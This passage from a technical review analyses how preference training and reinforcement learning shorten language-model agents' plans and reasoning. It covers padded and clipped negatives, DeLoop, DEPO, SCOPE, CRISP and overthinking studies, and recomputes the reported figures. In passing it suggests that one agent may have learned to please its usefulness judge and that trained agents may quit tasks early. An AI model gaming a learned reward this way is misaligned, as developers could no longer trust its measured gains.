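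The score of the 70-billion-parameter model, which did go through preference training, is in doubt. The paper and its conference version both give an average of 61.73 for its plans, but the five individual results (48.43, 49.66, 48.24, 45.23 and 80.05) average 54.32. For question answering, the paper gives an average of 85.60, but the individual results average 74.48. If the individual results are correct, the trained model's plans scored slightly below GPT-4o's. The discrepancy is small for the 405-billion-parameter model, whose plan results average 62.31.

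The paper reports no plan lengths, no rates of redundant actions, and no run without the padded negatives, so its experiments neither support nor contradict its claim that these negatives teach the model to avoid inefficient plans. Even if the trained models did write shorter plans, the padding might not be the reason, because the positive examples came from a search that already penalized irrelevant steps. Testing the claim would require training the same model with and without the padded plans and comparing the lengths of its successful plans. No published study seems to have done this. The nearest experiments degrade something other than the plan, remove steps instead of adding them, or use wasted steps that the agent took on its own.

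### Wrong descriptions that lead to worse plans

A language model can also leave the planning to a conventional program. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to translate a task from English into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. The planning program Fast Downward then searches for actions that reach the goal.

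To make negatives, they automatically alter a correct description and run the planner on it. They keep the altered description as a rejected example if the planner finds no solution or finds a plan substantially worse than the one for the original description. In a delivery task with a road map, for example, omitting the only road to the destination makes the task unsolvable, while omitting a short cut means the truck has to take a longer route.

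In this construction, the length of the rejected text is only weakly related to the length of the plan. The description without the short cut is one fact shorter than the correct one, but it produces a longer plan. A model can't learn to prefer or avoid it by counting tokens, at least if the alterations add facts about as often as they remove them. With padded plans it could, because a longer plan always means a longer text.

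The model, though, learns to describe a task accurately, and the detour only reveals that a description is wrong. The rule for keeping negatives catches only errors that make the plan worse. A description that invents a short cut would produce a shorter plan, so it would not qualify as a negative, even though the truck could never drive that route. The researchers also ran Fast Downward with a greedy search, which does not guarantee the shortest plan, so a harmless change in the description could lead to a worse plan by chance. Requiring the plan to be substantially worse reduces this risk.

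One of the measures that Jiang and colleagues report takes account of plan cost. It counts a description as consistent only if the resulting plan is similar to the reference plan and has about the same cost. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, consistency was 10.9% before training, 80.1% after imitation training, and 81.2% in a final setting that added preference training and let the model repair its description using the planner's error messages. The paper has no separate result for preference training, so its effect can't be distinguished from that of the repairs. Together they added between 1.1 and 2.7 points over imitation training for three of the four models. They added 7.9 points for the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, but most of that gain only recovered what the model had lost in imitation training. The results also don't separate unsolvable negatives from those that merely led to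 worse plans.

### Negatives with steps missing

*RoboEvolve* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) degrades plans by removing parts rather than adding them. It combines a model that plans tasks for a robot arm with a model that generates videos of the arm carrying out the plans. The planner proposes several plans for a task, and the one it proposes most often becomes the preferred example. One kind of negative is the second most frequent plan. The other is a copy of the preferred plan with parts cut out at random, used to penalize incomplete steps.

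For the apple task, clipping might remove the washing step, so that a dirty apple ends up in the fridge. Training on this pair teaches the model not to skip the wash, but the rejected plan is also shorter than the preferred one. By the earlier calculation, DPO can then lower its loss by making plans longer in general, just as padded negatives let it do so by making plans shorter.

Clipping can also go wrong when the preferred plan contains unnecessary steps. Removing one random action from the nine-step apple plan leaves a working plan in three cases out of nine, when the action is one of the two washes or the walk back. The rejected plan is then better than the preferred one, and training on the pair teaches the model to keep the unnecessary step. A vote does not prevent this, because a model may include the same unnecessary step in most of its plans.

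Without the pairs that compare plans, RoboEvolve's average success on EB-ALFRED, a set of 300 simulated household tasks, fell from 61.7% to 54.7%. On the 50 tasks that require the longest plans, it fell from 74% to 64%, a difference of five tasks. The pairs evidently helped, but the test removed the runner-up plans along with the clipped ones, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. It also doesn't show whether the model started adding steps, because no plan lengths are given.

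A developer could mix clipped and padded copies so that the rejected plans are, on average, as long as the preferred ones. The model could then no longer easily lower the loss at the start of training by favoring shorter or longer plans. It might still do so by favoring plans with less repetition, unless some of the preferred plans repeat actions for good reason.

*PlaSma* (2023) already used a mixture of this kind, but to train a separate checker rather than the planner. The checker, a small classifier, learned to tell valid next steps from invalid ones. It was trained on 47,000 examples produced from about 3,000 human-written plans, each pairing a partial plan with a possible next step. In the negative examples, the next step repeated an earlier one, came in the wrong order or skipped ahead. Whole padded plans used as negatives also penalize the correct actions after a detour, but these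 examples avoid that because each ends with the step being judged.

### The agent's own wasted steps

Two studies avoid artificial changes altogether by taking their negatives from what an agent actually tried or proposed.

In *World Modeling Makes a Better Planner*, Wang, Fei and colleagues (2025) have a model propose several actions at each point of a simulated household task. GPT-4o scores the proposals, giving redundant steps lower scores, and a search continues from the best ones until it reaches the goal. Each action on the successful path then becomes the preferred example, and the alternatives at the same point become the rejected ones. The method trains the model on these pairs with DPO and, in its full form, also trains it to predict the result of each action.

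The paper reports a 33.0% relative gain in "planning efficiency" over imitation. It calculates planning efficiency by multiplying the success rate by the ratio of the expert's solution length to the model's, with the ratio capped at 1. Since the success rate rose by 31.4%, nearly all of the gain comes from solving more tasks. The table shows planning efficiency divided by the success rate, which isolates the efficiency of successful attempts. A value of 1 means that these attempts are no longer than the expert's solutions.

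| Model | Rooms | Imitation | DPO | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | familiar | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | familiar | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-3.2 (11B) | familiar | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | new | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | new | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| LLaMA-3.2 (11B) | new | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Only the LLaMA model became clearly more efficient, and only in familiar rooms. LLaVA became less efficient in new rooms when trained with DPO alone. The better-trained models also solved additional tasks, which may have been harder to solve by the shortest route, so small changes in efficiency in either direction mean little.

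Wang and colleagues also counted errors made by the Qwen model in familiar rooms. Inefficiency errors fell from 141 after imitation to 93 after DPO and 78 with the full method. If these counts come from failed attempts, as the description suggests, part of the drop is due to fewer failures. The model failed 304, 253 and 230 times, so inefficiency errors per failure still fell, from 0.46 to 0.37 and 0.34. The agent may have learned to avoid waste mainly where it would have kept the agent from finishing within the 25-step limit. The study did not test a version in which GPT-4o ignored redundancy.

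The clearest evidence that wasteful negatives matter comes from *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which defines a looping action as a tool call that repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same response. If an agent loops and later moves on, the looping action becomes the rejected example and the first action that breaks the loop becomes the preferred one. Both are attached to the history just before the looping action. Building these pairs doesn't require knowing whether the attempt succeeded.

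They trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 such pairs from CodeGym, a collection of tasks that require many tool calls. They then tested it on 300 new tasks, regularly replacing its older history with a summary. The table compares this with other ways of training the same model. Step counts are averages over all attempts.

| Training | Attempts with a loop | Success | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 |
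| Imitation of successful attempts | 42.7% | 21.3% | 10.61 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by outcome | 34.7% | 25.7% | 10.99 |
| Imitation of the loop-breaking actions only | 37.7% | 21.3% | not reported |
| DPO, looping against loop-breaking actions | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.67 |

The last two rows use the same preferred actions. Adding the looping actions as negatives cut the share of attempts with a loop from 37.7% to 6.1%, so the model learned something from them that it did not learn from the good examples alone. Training on the same pairs with KTO lowered the share to 12.6%. Pairs ranked by outcome reduced looping much less.

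The drop in steps is larger than the loops can explain. Before training, attempts with a loop contained 6.5 looping actions on average, or about 3.7 per attempt overall. Deleting all of them would have lowered the average from 15.0 steps to about 11.3, yet the trained model took 4.67. Even the untrained model's loop-free attempts averaged about 9. Avoiding a loop may save other steps too, but the preferred action in each training pair always comes from a later point in the attempt than the rejected one, so the model may have learned to skip ahead or finish early. In that case, many failures just became shorter. However, larger models also succeeded more often, which giving up early wouldn't produce. The success rate rose from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B.

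The 8-billion-parameter model still repeated some calls after training, but more of those repeats were useful because the response had changed since the earlier call. Such calls made up 69.8% of the remaining repeats, compared with 29.9% before training. A variant trained on pairs from several environments also looped less in other environments, although its success rate sometimes fell. On ScienceWorld, the share of attempts with loops fell from 96.5% to 83.5%, and success fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

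DeLoop's rule detects only waste that leaves an exact duplicate in the record. In the nine-step apple plan, it would flag the second wash if the simulator's response is the same both times. It would miss the walk back to the countertop, where the response is new because the apple is no longer there.

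## Experiments that rank successful attempts by their cost

Comparing the nine-step apple plan with the seven-step one would show that the walk back to the countertop was unnecessary, even if nobody could identify the redundant steps in advance. Researchers have built such comparisons into labels, preference pairs and rewards.

### How DEPO sorts attempts

DEPO is the variant of KTO with a bonus for efficient successes. To build its training data, Chen and colleagues ran a tree search in which DeepSeek-V3 supplied the thoughts and actions, up to 50 actions deep. Each attempt ended with a reward between 0 and 1. They then prepared the examples in three stages:

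- Reward: on BabyAI an attempt needed at least 0.9 to count as desirable, and on WebShop it needed a perfect 1. In both environments, attempts that earned at least 0.7 but less than 0.9 counted as undesirable. They discarded anything lower.
- Length: desirable attempts had fewer than seven steps and undesirable ones more than seven.
- Wording: GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the thought before each action and left the actions alone. Chen and colleagues made sure that desirable attempts ended up with fewer tokens per step.

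BabyAI's reward probably already falls as the number of steps rises. A threshold of 0.9 would make little sense if every success earned 1 and every failure 0. The mean reward was also below the success rate for every trained model, for example 0.82 against 0.88 for Llama after DEPO. If failures earn 0, the cut-off at 0.7 removed all of them, and the BabyAI data consist of quick successes marked desirable and slow successes marked undesirable. This ranks successes by number of steps, but across tasks rather than within each task, so a task that needs eight steps can supply only undesirable examples.

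On WebShop, the reward measures how well the purchase fits the request, so the undesirable examples include purchases that were nearly right. It is unclear from the description whether a perfect purchase in nine steps was labeled undesirable or excluded. If it was excluded, the WebShop data contain no successful attempts labeled undesirable for being too long.

The ordinary KTO baseline seems to have used the same examples, so it also learned from data in which the desirable attempts had fewer steps and shorter thoughts. The difference between KTO and DEPO therefore measures only the effect of the bonus. Any effect of the labels must be part of the difference between imitation and KTO.

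### Tokens and steps under DEPO

Chen and colleagues first trained each model to imitate desirable attempts, 972 from BabyAI and 3,732 from WebShop. The second stage used 512 desirable and 471 undesirable attempts from BabyAI, and 1,567 of each kind from WebShop.

| Environment and model | Training | Success rate | Tokens, all attempts | Steps, all attempts | Tokens, successes | Steps, successes |
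|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama (8B) | Imitation | 0.47 | 840 | 6.38 | 812 | 6.50 |
| | KTO | 0.48 | 776 | 8.96 | 567 | 6.88 |
| | DEPO | 0.50 | 633 | 7.80 | 500 | 6.83 |
| WebShop, Qwen (7B) | Imitation | 0.44 | 1,014 | 6.34 | 828 | 6.25 |
| | KTO | 0.54 | 886 | 8.18 | 645 | 6.88 |
| | DEPO | 0.56 | 726 | 7.73 | 669 | 7.35 |
| BabyAI, Llama (8B) | Imitation | 0.77 | 836 | 13.09 | 365 | 5.61 |
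| | KTO | 0.87 | 342 | 10.14 | 145 | 4.35 |
| | DEPO | 0.88 | 327 | 9.32 | 145 | 4.09 |
| BabyAI, Qwen (7B) | Imitation | 0.47 | 2,062 | 22.51 | 641 | 5.98 |
| | KTO | 0.58 | 1,199 | 22.81 | 350 | 5.67 |
| | DEPO | 0.75 | 893 | 16.67 | 464 | 7.03 |

The reduction in tokens is large, and most of it appears with KTO alone. The abstract's figure of 60.9% compares DEPO with imitation for Llama on BabyAI, and KTO without the bonus had already achieved 59.1%. In Llama's successful BabyAI attempts, KTO cut the text per step from about 65 tokens to 33. The imitation model was trained only on desirable examples, so this drop came either from the contrast with undesirable ones or from the extra training on desirable ones. The rewriting stage had made tokens per step differ reliably between the two sets, so a drop would be expected if the model learned that difference.

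The best evidence on the number of steps comes from Llama on BabyAI. Its successful attempts averaged 5.61 steps with the imitation model and 4.35 with the KTO model, while its success rate rose. If the KTO model still solved every task that the imitation model had solved, its average on those tasks must have been 4.8 steps or fewer, even if each newly solved task took only one step. So some plans did get shorter, unless the KTO model stopped solving some of the longer tasks.

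Qwen's successful attempts on BabyAI ended up longer than after imitation, averaging 7.03 steps instead of 5.98. As in the earlier comparison with KTO, this may be because the newly solved tasks needed more steps. If the tasks it could already solve took as many steps as before, an average of 8.8 steps on the new ones would explain the whole increase.

That explanation fits Llama's WebShop results less well. KTO raised its success rate by only one point, so the newly solved tasks would have to average about 25 steps to explain why the average rose from 6.50 to 6.88. Either the model solved a rather different set of tasks, or its successful plans became slightly longer despite labels that favoured short ones.

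The formula for steps over all attempts implies that Llama's failures on WebShop averaged 6.3 steps after imitation, 10.9 after KTO and 8.8 after DEPO. The mean reward over all attempts fell from 0.79 after imitation to 0.67 after KTO, then rose to 0.72 after DEPO. If success means a reward of 1, the average failure earned 0.60 after imitation but only 0.37 after KTO. Training against nearly right purchases may have made them less likely without making perfect ones much more likely, so that more attempts went on longer and ended without a purchase.

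### What the efficiency bonus changes

DEPO's loss for a desirable attempt e, with the settings that Chen and colleagues used, is 1 − σ(u), where

u = β × (log[π(e)/ref(e)] + b(e) − z)

b(e) = α₁/(tokens per step) + α₂/(number of steps).

Here ref is the imitation model, and z is KTO's baseline for how far the model as a whole has drifted. Ordinary KTO leaves out b. The number of steps and tokens in a recorded attempt does not depend on the model's parameters, so b has no gradient of its own. If z counts as a constant, as it does in standard KTO, the gradient of the loss is

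−β × σ(u) × (1 − σ(u)) × ∇ log π(e).

Training makes the recorded attempt more likely with or without the bonus b, which affects only the weight σ(u) × (1 − σ(u)). That weight peaks at 0.25 when u = 0 and falls off on both sides.

At the start of this stage, the two models are identical and z is zero, so u equals β × b, which is positive. A larger bonus moves u further from the peak, so the more efficient attempt gets slightly less weight. With β = 0.2, both α values at 3, and 35 tokens per step, a four-step attempt starts with about 0.4% less weight than a six-step one. As training makes both attempts more likely, the shorter one's disadvantage grows, though it never exceeds 5%. The order reverses only if an attempt's log ratio falls more than about 0.7 below the baseline, which should be uncommon for examples that training is making more likely.

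Chen and colleagues describe the bonus as enlarging the margin for efficient attempts. But the bonus raises those attempts' scores in the formula without changing the model, so the model has less left to learn from them.

The small change in weights may not explain the gap between KTO and DEPO, because one of DEPO's ablations suggests that nearly identical training can move success rates by five to eight percentage points. With α₂ set to zero, only the token part of the bonus remains, and at 35 tokens per step it can change a weight by no more than 2%. If the code follows the printed formula, that run is almost a repeat of KTO. Yet Qwen's success rate on BabyAI was 0.66, compared with 0.58 under KTO, and Llama's on WebShop was 0.43, compared with 0.48 under KTO.

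The opposite ablation, with a bonus for steps alone, doesn't show the intended effect on plan length either. Llama's successful BabyAI attempts took 6.01 steps, compared with 4.35 under KTO with no bonus. Using both bonuses performed best on most measures, but the paper gives one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs. DEPO's benefit over KTO is therefore uncertain.

### A penalty that is largest for the shortest attempts

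Chen and colleagues also tested a penalty on undesirable attempts, but it did not improve results overall. Both models succeeded less often in both environments. For Llama on BabyAI, the average number of steps over all attempts rose by 39.4%, from 9.3 to about 13.

The experiment gave the most wasteful attempts the smallest penalty, so it doesn't show that penalising waste fails. The penalty used the same expression as the bonus, with the number of steps in the denominator. With α₂ = 3, the step part is 0.375 for an undesirable attempt of 8 steps and 0.1 for one of 30 steps.

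The penalty, too, affects training only through the weights. If it is added to the implied reward, u for an undesirable attempt becomes β × (z − log[π(e)/ref(e)] − p), where p is the penalty. As training makes undesirable attempts less likely, u rises above zero, and p lowers it towards the value at which the weight peaks. The penalty therefore adds pressure mainly on the shorter undesirable attempts. This is consistent with the rise in steps, but the weights change by less than 10%, so variation between runs may explain some of the rise. A test of penalising waste would need a term that grows with the number of steps.

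### Pairs that compare attempts at the same task

Ranking a pair by cost requires no fixed threshold, such as seven steps, because both attempts are at the same task. Researchers who want shorter mathematics answers similarly pair short correct answers with long ones.

For most tasks, Tajwar and colleagues sampled 20 attempts from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They paired the success that took the fewest turns, as the preferred example, with a random attempt that either failed or took many more turns to succeed. Picking the rejected attempt at random instead of taking the worst one kept the data varied. The 5,260 pairs came from ten groups of tasks, including Twenty Questions, Wordle, Battleship and a customer-service role in which the agent diagnoses a fault.

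Training raised the average success rate by a relative 47% and reduced the average number of turns. The training pairs include both failures and slow successes, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from ranking successes by turns and how much from preferring successes to failures.

One of their tests rules out a simple preference for stopping early. In the bandit task, the agent tries options that pay out like slot machines for 20 turns, then names the one with the highest average payout. After training on only the other nine groups, the model named the right option in 62.25% of cases, up from 42.25%. Since the number of turns is fixed, the model must have chosen its trials better or drawn better conclusions from them.

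Choosing the fastest of many attempts also rewards luck. Suppose a first guess in Twenty Questions is right 5% of the time. Then there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts opens with a correct guess, and that attempt becomes the preferred example. The agent that happens to look on the right countertop first presents the same hindsight problem. Over many tasks, good questions recur while the lucky guesses vary, so the model may still learn the better strategy, but the pairs also push it towards guessing too soon.

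Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TodoEvolve*, rank something one level higher. They train a model with 14 billion parameters to write the planning software that another agent will use, including how to split up a task and when to revise the plan. A pair holds two such designs for one task. If only one leads to the right answer, it wins. If both do, the cheaper one wins, with the cost defined as

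C × exp(λ₁ × errors + λ₂ × (1 − stability) + λ₃ × planning cost/execution cost),

where C is the total cost of the attempt and stability measures how smoothly it ran. The last term discourages designs that spend more on planning than the work justifies. Two successes form a pair only if their costs differ by more than a set margin, which keeps out many differences due to chance. The training itself uses the DPO loss on 2,000 pairs.

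The resulting agent was the most accurate of eight systems on three sets of research questions, but it also took the most steps on all three. On GAIA's text-only level 2 questions, it answered 57.1% correctly in an average of 9.1 steps, while the next most accurate system answered 30.0% in 4.1 steps. Its average cost was the highest on one set and the second highest on the other two. These counts include failures, and a system that solves harder questions may need more steps, so they don't show that its successful plans were wasteful or that the cost ranking made them cheap.

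The ablation in *TodoEvolve* comes closer to isolating the effect of training on pairs that favor the cheaper attempt. On GAIA's second level, the preference-trained model cost less to run than the model trained only by imitation. But it also had no example designs in its prompt, which shortened its input. Restoring the examples raised accuracy from 55.8% to 72.1%, along with steps and cost. Isolating the effect of the pairs would require comparing the two training methods with the same prompt.

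A pair meant to teach efficiency may differ in something else instead. In *SimpleDeepSearcher*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) wanted a search agent with 7 billion parameters to prefer correct answers with efficient reasoning and searches. The preferred texts were a 32-billion-parameter model's answers that passed checks on format and reasoning, and the rejected texts were the small model's answers that failed them. The reasoning check limits length and the use of words such as "alternatively" and "wait".

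The two texts in each of the roughly 875 pairs therefore come from different models. The loss can fall if the small model picks up the large model's vocabulary, formatting or general style, whether or not it searches more efficiently. DPO raised the share of answers judged correct from 76.8% to 79.2% on the Bamboogle test and from 36.9% to 37.9% on 103 GAIA questions, a gain of one question. Sun and colleagues measured redundancy only for their imitation stage and on a different model. There, the average output fell from 867 to 582 units of length, but the number of searches fell only from 2.39 to 2.33.

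### Comparing successes during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning already produces several attempts at each task, so a developer can compare the successful ones without collecting separate pairs. The comparison also stays up to date during training, so an eight-step success may count as short early on and long later.

Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success and Failure*, did this for agents that operate desktop software by looking at screenshots. Their method, LACL-GUI, extends an earlier one called REAL, which treats training as a matter of separating successes from failures. Each attempt has a score s, the average over its steps of how much the log probability of the agent's action has risen since the attempt took place. REAL's loss is

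log(1 + Σ exp(−s)) + log(1 + Σ exp(s)),

where the first sum covers the successes and the second the failures. A success with a low score gets a large weight in the update, because the model has not yet learned much from it.

LACL-GUI adds 0.03 × (number of steps − average number of steps) to the score of each success. In a group with one success of 8 steps and another of 14, both start with a weight of 0.333 under REAL. Under LACL-GUI, the shorter one starts with 0.364 and the longer one with 0.304. At equal scores, this adjustment always gives the shorter success more weight, because exp(−s) falls steadily, whereas the weight in DEPO peaks in the middle. Training still makes the longer success more likely, but by a smaller amount.

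Gu and colleagues prove that the value of the loss is almost the same as under REAL, and infer that the preference for success over failure is intact. In the example, the loss on the successes changes by less than 0.3%, but the weights, which determine what the model learns, change by about 9%.

The method also grades failures by comparing each failed attempt with the shortest known success at the task, screenshot by screenshot, to find the first point where the two screens look clearly different. The longer the attempt continues after that point, the more heavily the method penalizes it, so an attempt that almost succeeded gets a lighter penalty. The method's weakness is that it counts nearly all of an agent's steps as errors if the agent takes a different but sensible route from the start.

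To check efficiency, they compared attempt lengths only on tasks where the untrained model, REAL and LACL-GUI had the same outcome.

| Model (8B) | Success rate, all tasks | Steps on tasks that all three solved | Steps on tasks that all three failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.7% | 19.84 | not given in the text |
| REAL | 47.3% | 9.13 | 29.87 |
| LACL-GUI | 50.0% | 8.19 | 26.72 |

LACL-GUI's successes were 10.3% shorter than REAL's. Newly solved tasks cannot distort this comparison, so it is good evidence that the agent took more direct routes on the same tasks. However, the difference is less than one step and is reported without a spread across runs. The same 222 tasks were also used for both training and evaluation, so the shorter routes may partly reflect practice on those tasks.

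The drop from 19.84 steps to 9.13 under REAL is more surprising, because REAL's labels record only success or failure, yet this drop makes up over 90% of the total reduction. Averaging is the most likely reason. Each score is a mean over steps, so an action in an 8-step success is reinforced twice as strongly as an action in a 16-step success with the same total weight. Fatemi and colleagues described a related incentive in PPO. Depending on how it treats length, an objective can therefore favour short successes without ranking them by cost.

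The ablations don't show which part of LACL-GUI saved the remaining step, because no run included the length term for successes without the grading of failures, or the reverse. Adding the whole objective to a system that used GRPO raised success from 47.2% to 50.0%, a difference of six tasks. Varying the similarity threshold for screenshots between 0.80 and 0.90 changed success by at most half a percentage point.

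Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, put the comparison into the reward. Each success is compared with every other success at the same task in the current group. For two attempts with Tᵢ and Tⱼ steps, the score of the first is

σ((log Tⱼ − log Tᵢ)/0.1) = Tⱼ¹⁰/(Tᵢ¹⁰ + Tⱼ¹⁰).

Each successful attempt gets a bonus of five times its average score, and failures get none. If the seven-step and nine-step apple plans were the only successes in a group, the short plan would score 0.925 and the long one 0.075. The scores depend only on the ratio of the lengths, so plans of 14 and 18 steps would get the same two scores. Scores average one half across the successes, so shorter plans get a larger share of the total bonus, but the total does not grow as plans get shorter.

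Under plain GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds. With the bonus, short successes score above the group's average and long ones score below it, so training makes the long ones less likely even though they reached the goal.

In SCOPE's second component, the model reviews its own attempts, including successful ones, and writes a short correction for each step it considers a mistake. Training then moves the model's behaviour at those steps towards what it would do if it could see the correction. In a sample of WebShop attempts, 29.8% of the steps in successful attempts were errors. Liu and colleagues instruct the model to judge each decision by what the agent could know at the time, the same standard that Ding and colleagues set for redundant actions.

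With Qwen3-32B on familiar ALFWorld tasks, SCOPE succeeded in 99.2% of attempts and plain GRPO in 85.2%. Averaged over all attempts, including failures, SCOPE took 7.7 steps and GRPO took 22.0. SCOPE's fewer failures cannot account for the whole difference. If an attempt ends after 50 actions, as in ALFWorld's original training runs, GRPO's successes must have averaged at least 17.1 steps even if every failure ran to the limit, while SCOPE's averaged at most 7.8. On 134 unfamiliar tasks, GRPO's successes averaged at least 9.9 steps and SCOPE's at most 9.8, but the gap would be about three steps if failures reached the limit under both methods.

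SCOPE's successful plans were clearly shorter, but either component could have shortened them. In an ablation on a 3-billion-parameter model, success fell from 98.4% to 93.0% without the length reward, a difference of seven successes in 128 attempts. Liu and colleagues report that attempts were also generally longer without it after the first phase of training. A simpler bonus based on absolute length reached 97.7%, one success fewer than the pairwise version. These results support rewarding short successes in some way but give little reason to prefer the pairwise form.

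The strength of the preference may also matter. Changing the 0.1 in the formula to 0.05, which favours the shortest success more sharply, gave a success rate of 93.8%, hardly better than with no length reward.

### Counting useful steps instead of all steps

All these methods treat longer successful attempts as worse, but the extra steps can be useful checks, as they often were for the car-booking agents. In *CRISP*, Mo, Yan and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by rewarding a correct attempt for the share of its steps that are useful.

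They train agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. To find out which steps are useful, a large language model reads a finished attempt backwards from the answer. At each step it asks whether the step supplied evidence for the answer, or led to evidence, that the later useful steps don't already cover. A smaller model with 9 billion parameters learns to reproduce these judgments in a single reading. A correct answer then earns

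1 + 0.1 × K/(K + 0.7 × R),

where K is the number of useful steps and R the number of redundant ones. A wrong answer earns nothing. An attempt with six useful steps and no others gets the full bonus of 0.1, and so does one with twelve. If the agent adds six redundant steps to six useful ones, the bonus drops to 0.059.

The table compares CRISP with plain outcome-based reinforcement learning and with OTC-GRPO, which penalises every tool call. BrowseComp questions require facts that are hard to find online, and HLE-Verified contains expert-level exam questions.

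| Training | BrowseComp: accuracy | Turns | HLE-Verified: accuracy | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 36.2% | 30.95 | 33.0% | 9.86 |
| OTC-GRPO | 29.4% | 21.15 | 31.9% | 4.55 |
| CRISP | 35.7% | 26.28 | 33.4% | 6.58 |

CRISP used 15.1% fewer turns on BrowseComp and 33.2% fewer on HLE-Verified, at about the same accuracy. Penalising every call reduced turns further but lowered accuracy by nearly seven points on BrowseComp, where questions need the most searching. The turn counts include wrong answers, which make up about two thirds of the attempts, so part of CRISP's reduction may come from giving up earlier on questions the agent would have got wrong anyway.

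Mo and colleagues report that, among correct answers, the share of useful steps rose from 34.1% to 41.1% on BrowseComp and from 42.1% to 53.1% on HLE-Verified. The small model that judged usefulness also assigned the reward, so the agent may have learned to produce steps that this model rates as useful. But the agent's behaviour on BrowseComp did change in a sensible direction. Searches fell from 29.0 to 23.5 per question, while visits to the pages it found rose from 1.15 to 1.95.

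Mo and colleagues separately tested the small model's judgments on agents that had never trained with it. They took 100 attempts by the outcome-only agent, removed the final answers and let the agent continue from all or part of its own record. It answered 35% correctly with the full record, 33% with only the steps judged useful and 27% with only the steps judged redundant. With only the useful steps, it also needed about three fewer turns in total than with the full record. The judgments evidently carry some information, though the two partial-record scores are only two and eight questions below the full-record score.

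The labels also reflect hindsight bias, because they count a reasonable search that found nothing as redundant. The bias matters less in a reward that applies to many attempts than in a single pair, but it still discourages some searches that were worth trying.

Finally, Mo and colleagues removed the efficiency reward and continued training on HLE-Verified with a reward for the outcome alone. The CRISP agent still used 6.43 turns, while the agent never trained with the efficiency reward used 10.18. Both answered between 33% and 34% of questions correctly. An outcome reward does not push an agent back to longer routes once shorter ones have become the more likely way to succeed.

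## Experiments on shortening written reasoning

Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison of short and long successes than agent tasks do. A developer can sample many solutions to one problem, check the answers automatically, and pair a short correct solution with a long correct one. Luck matters less than in an agent task such as searching for an apple, because the problem contains everything the model needs. The models in these experiments write out their reasoning before answering, sometimes over thousands of tokens.

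### The shortest correct solution against the longest

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, studied QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. Asked for the sum of 2 and 3, it reached the answer in 39 tokens and then worked it out twelve more times, using 901 tokens in all. They call each stretch of text that arrives at an answer a "solution". In more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct solution, the first solution was correct. The model also repeated itself more on easy problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it wrote an average of 3.7 solutions per problem at the two easiest levels and 3.0 at the two hardest.

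To build preference pairs, they sampled ten responses to each training problem, discarded the wrong ones and used the longest as the rejected example. They compared four choices for the preferred example:

- the shortest correct response, which still contained 2.5 solutions on average
- a response cut off after its first correct solution
- a response cut off after its second correct solution, which keeps one check
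- a response reduced to solutions that each take a new approach

The table shows the results on MATH500. Besides DPO, they used SimPO, its length-averaging variant.

| Training | Preferred example | Accuracy | Tokens | Solutions per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93.0% | 2,408 | 3.2 |
| Imitation | shortest response | 93.2% | 2,360 | 3.0 |
| DPO | shortest response | 94.0% | 1,930 | 2.7 |
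| SimPO | shortest response | 92.4% | 1,872 | 2.5 |
| SimPO | first correct solution | 91.0% | 1,016 | 1.4 |
| SimPO | first correct solution and a check | 92.8% | 1,331 | 1.9 |
| SimPO | different approaches | 91.8% | 1,286 | 1.7 |

Imitation and DPO used the same kind of preferred example here, so comparing them roughly shows what the negatives added. Imitating the shortest responses reduced token use by only 2%, while DPO, which also used the longest responses as negatives, reduced it by 20% with no loss of accuracy. The model evidently learned something from the long successes that it did not learn from the short ones alone, as it did from the looping actions in DeLoop.

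Most of the saving came from writing fewer repeat solutions, not shorter ones. Dividing tokens by solutions gives about 750 tokens per solution before training and about 700 after training with one check. The rejected texts in these pairs are close to padded negatives because they also solve the problem and then continue, but here the model produced the padding itself.

Removing the check saved another 315 tokens per problem, but the model solved nine fewer of the 500 problems. Chen, Xu and colleagues therefore kept the check and tested that version on easier and harder problems.

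| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV (elementary school) | 96.9% | 96.8% | 742 | 382 | 49% |
| GSM8K (grade school) | 94.8% | 96.0% | 773 | 417 | 46% |
| MATH500 (competitions) | 93.0% | 92.8% | 2,408 | 1,331 | 45% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.6% | 59.1% | 3,228 | 2,086 | 35% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 46.7% | 43.3% | 9,481 | 5,155 | 46% |

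The paper's introduction gives the saving on MATH500 as 48.6%, but that is the figure for ASDIV. The drop in accuracy on AIME is one problem out of 30, which is too small to show a loss. Tokens per solution fell by about 17% on AIME, compared with 7% on MATH500, so training seems to have shortened the working itself as well as the repetition on the hardest problems.

### Long wrong answers and long correct ones as negatives

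*Kimi k1.5* (2025), the Kimi Team's report on a reasoning model of that name, describes four "long2short" methods for getting a model that reasons briefly from one that reasons at length. In the DPO version, the preferred example is the shortest correct solution in a sample. The rejected examples are longer solutions that are either wrong or correct but at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one.

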